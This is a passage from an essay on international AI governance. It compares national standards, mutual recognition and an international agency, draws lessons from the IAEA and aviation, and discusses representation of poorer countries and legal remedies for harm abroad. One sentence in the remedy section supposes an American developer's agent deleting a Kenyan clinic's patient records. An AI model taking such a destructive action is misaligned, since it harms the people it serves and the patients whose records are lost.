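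Aviation also shows how recognition can spread a mistake. The US aviation regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's employees, and other countries largely relied on its approval. Two crashes killed 346 people. After the second, in March 2019, China and many other countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did. A recognition agreement for AI should therefore let any member immediately suspend its acceptance of a foreign report and demand the evidence behind it.

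IAEA inspectors go into nuclear sites themselves, which makes the nuclear comparison more attractive to people who worry about catastrophe. But their main task there is to account for material. They treat eight kilograms of plutonium as enough that someone could make a bomb, and they can measure what a country has declared, seal it and return to count it again. Nobody can account for a model this way, because someone can copy its weights onto a few disks and leave the original unchanged.

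Computing hardware is easier to count because the largest training runs need many thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use huge amounts of electricity. Inspectors might therefore be able to verify a limit on the size of training runs, but they could not tell from the chips whether a company's tests were honest or whether anyone could stop its agents.

The IAEA's political limits are even more relevant. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which civilian sites to offer. An AI agency with the same arrangement would have the least authority in the two countries that matter most. Both could also block the final sanction, because they can veto action by the Security Council. Even without a veto, reporting a country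 to the Council may not stop it. The IAEA reported North Korea in 1993, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### Three designs

| | Shared standards, national enforcement | Mutual recognition among willing states | International agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | International standards bodies; each country decides what to make law | The members agree on a common minimum | Its member states |
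| Who checks companies? | National regulators and evaluators | Evaluators that any member has approved | The agency, or national regulators that it audits |
| Who imposes penalties? | Each country | Each country; members can also withdraw recognition | Usually member states |
| Main weakness | Countries can ignore the standards or enforce them badly | A lax member's mistakes spread to the others | The leading AI powers may refuse to join |

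The designs can be combined, but only the first is available now. It needs no treaty, and a government could adopt a common format for test reports next year without giving up any control. However, it provides no remedy if a country that hosts a frontier developer chooses not to enforce the standards.

Mutual recognition deals with part of that problem by giving companies a reason to want good regulation at home. A developer whose national regulator belongs to the group would need one evaluation, while one from outside would need several. Network members could start with system-card checks and reports on completed tests, and leave release decisions to each country. This seems the best next step, provided members repeat a random sample of one another's evaluations. Otherwise, countries might compete for AI companies by approving lenient evaluators.

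Unlike the other two, an agency with its own inspectors could check on a government that is hiding its programme. That would be valuable for a danger that crosses borders within minutes, but the agency would need consent from the United States and China, and neither seems close to giving it. An agency that only audits regulators is more realistic, though even ICAO benefited from an incentive that AI lacks, because the countries with the biggest aircraft industries wanted foreign airports to accept their planes.

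### Countries without a seat

In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) took part in all of them. Another 118 countries, or about 61% of the UN's members, took part in none.

Those countries live with the results anyway. Lamanauskas described the likely alternative to global rules as "national frameworks applied globally", in which companies apply a few countries' rules wherever they operate. A drafting group with no speakers of Swahili or Bengali may not think to require safety tests in those languages. It may also concentrate on dangers that worry rich countries and overlook the people who label training data for low pay.

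MAP-AI's *Centering human rights in AI governance*, the October letter whose signatories are mostly from the global majority, makes the most developed case on this subject. It asks governments to base cooperation on international human rights law and warns against using urgency as an excuse to exclude people. It also argues that concern about future AI should add to, not displace, attention to existing harms such as discrimination, surveillance and unlawful military uses.

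The letter rejects a comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator in favour of several coherent, overlapping initiatives. The UN would build agreement on a basic set of issues and coordinate the work, while the AI summits would raise money and hold participants to their promises. This is realistic because no one is about to create a global regulator, but it could make representation worse. A large company can send different people to ISO, the ITU, the UN and every summit, whereas a ministry with three people working on AI has to choose. The letter's approach needs money for travel, translation and technical staff, and a rule that the main decisions are made in one or two places.

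A formal seat may not be enough. At the Geneva summit, Baerbock was asked how to give poorer countries more than "a performative seat at the table." The UN also announced an AI for Good Global Commission there, with more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics and other signatories of an open letter criticised it for having no members from civil society or universities. The commission cannot make rules, so the damage is limited, but a standards committee with the same membership would be a serious problem. Pielemeier notes the MAP-AI letter's view that assessments work better when companies, civil society, academics and technical experts develop the framework together. One way to act on this would be to require any body that drafts a global standard to publish who attended, who paid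 for them and how it answered each objection.

### Remedy for people harmed abroad

Having a say in drafting standards does not help someone already harmed by a foreign company's AI system. Suppose an American developer's agent deletes the patient records of a clinic in Kenya. The clinic could sue in Kenya, but the developer might argue that Kenyan courts have no authority over it. Meta made that argument when content moderators sued it there, and Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected it in September 2024. Even if the clinic won, it might have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment. If it sued in the United States instead, it would have to pay American lawyers and prove negligence from logs that the developer holds.

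The MAP-AI letter asks leading AI companies to follow the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises, which offer a cheaper way to pursue complaints. Every government that adheres to the guidelines must run a contact point that hears complaints about its companies' conduct abroad. The contact point can mediate and publish its conclusions, but it cannot order a company to pay.

Aviation law handles this better. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline must pay proven damages for a passenger's death or injury in an accident on an international flight, up to roughly $200,000, even if it was not at fault. The passenger's family can often sue in the passenger's home country. An AI standard could copy both features by requiring developers to accept claims in the courts of the place where the harm occurred, name a local representative to receive them, and pay proven losses up to a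 fixed amount regardless of fault. The AI Act already requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. Kenya could pass the same rule, but a developer might ignore it. A group of states could make accepting foreign claims a condition of mutual recognition, so that a company that refused to answer to a Kenyan court could no longer rely on a single evaluation to enter the larger markets.
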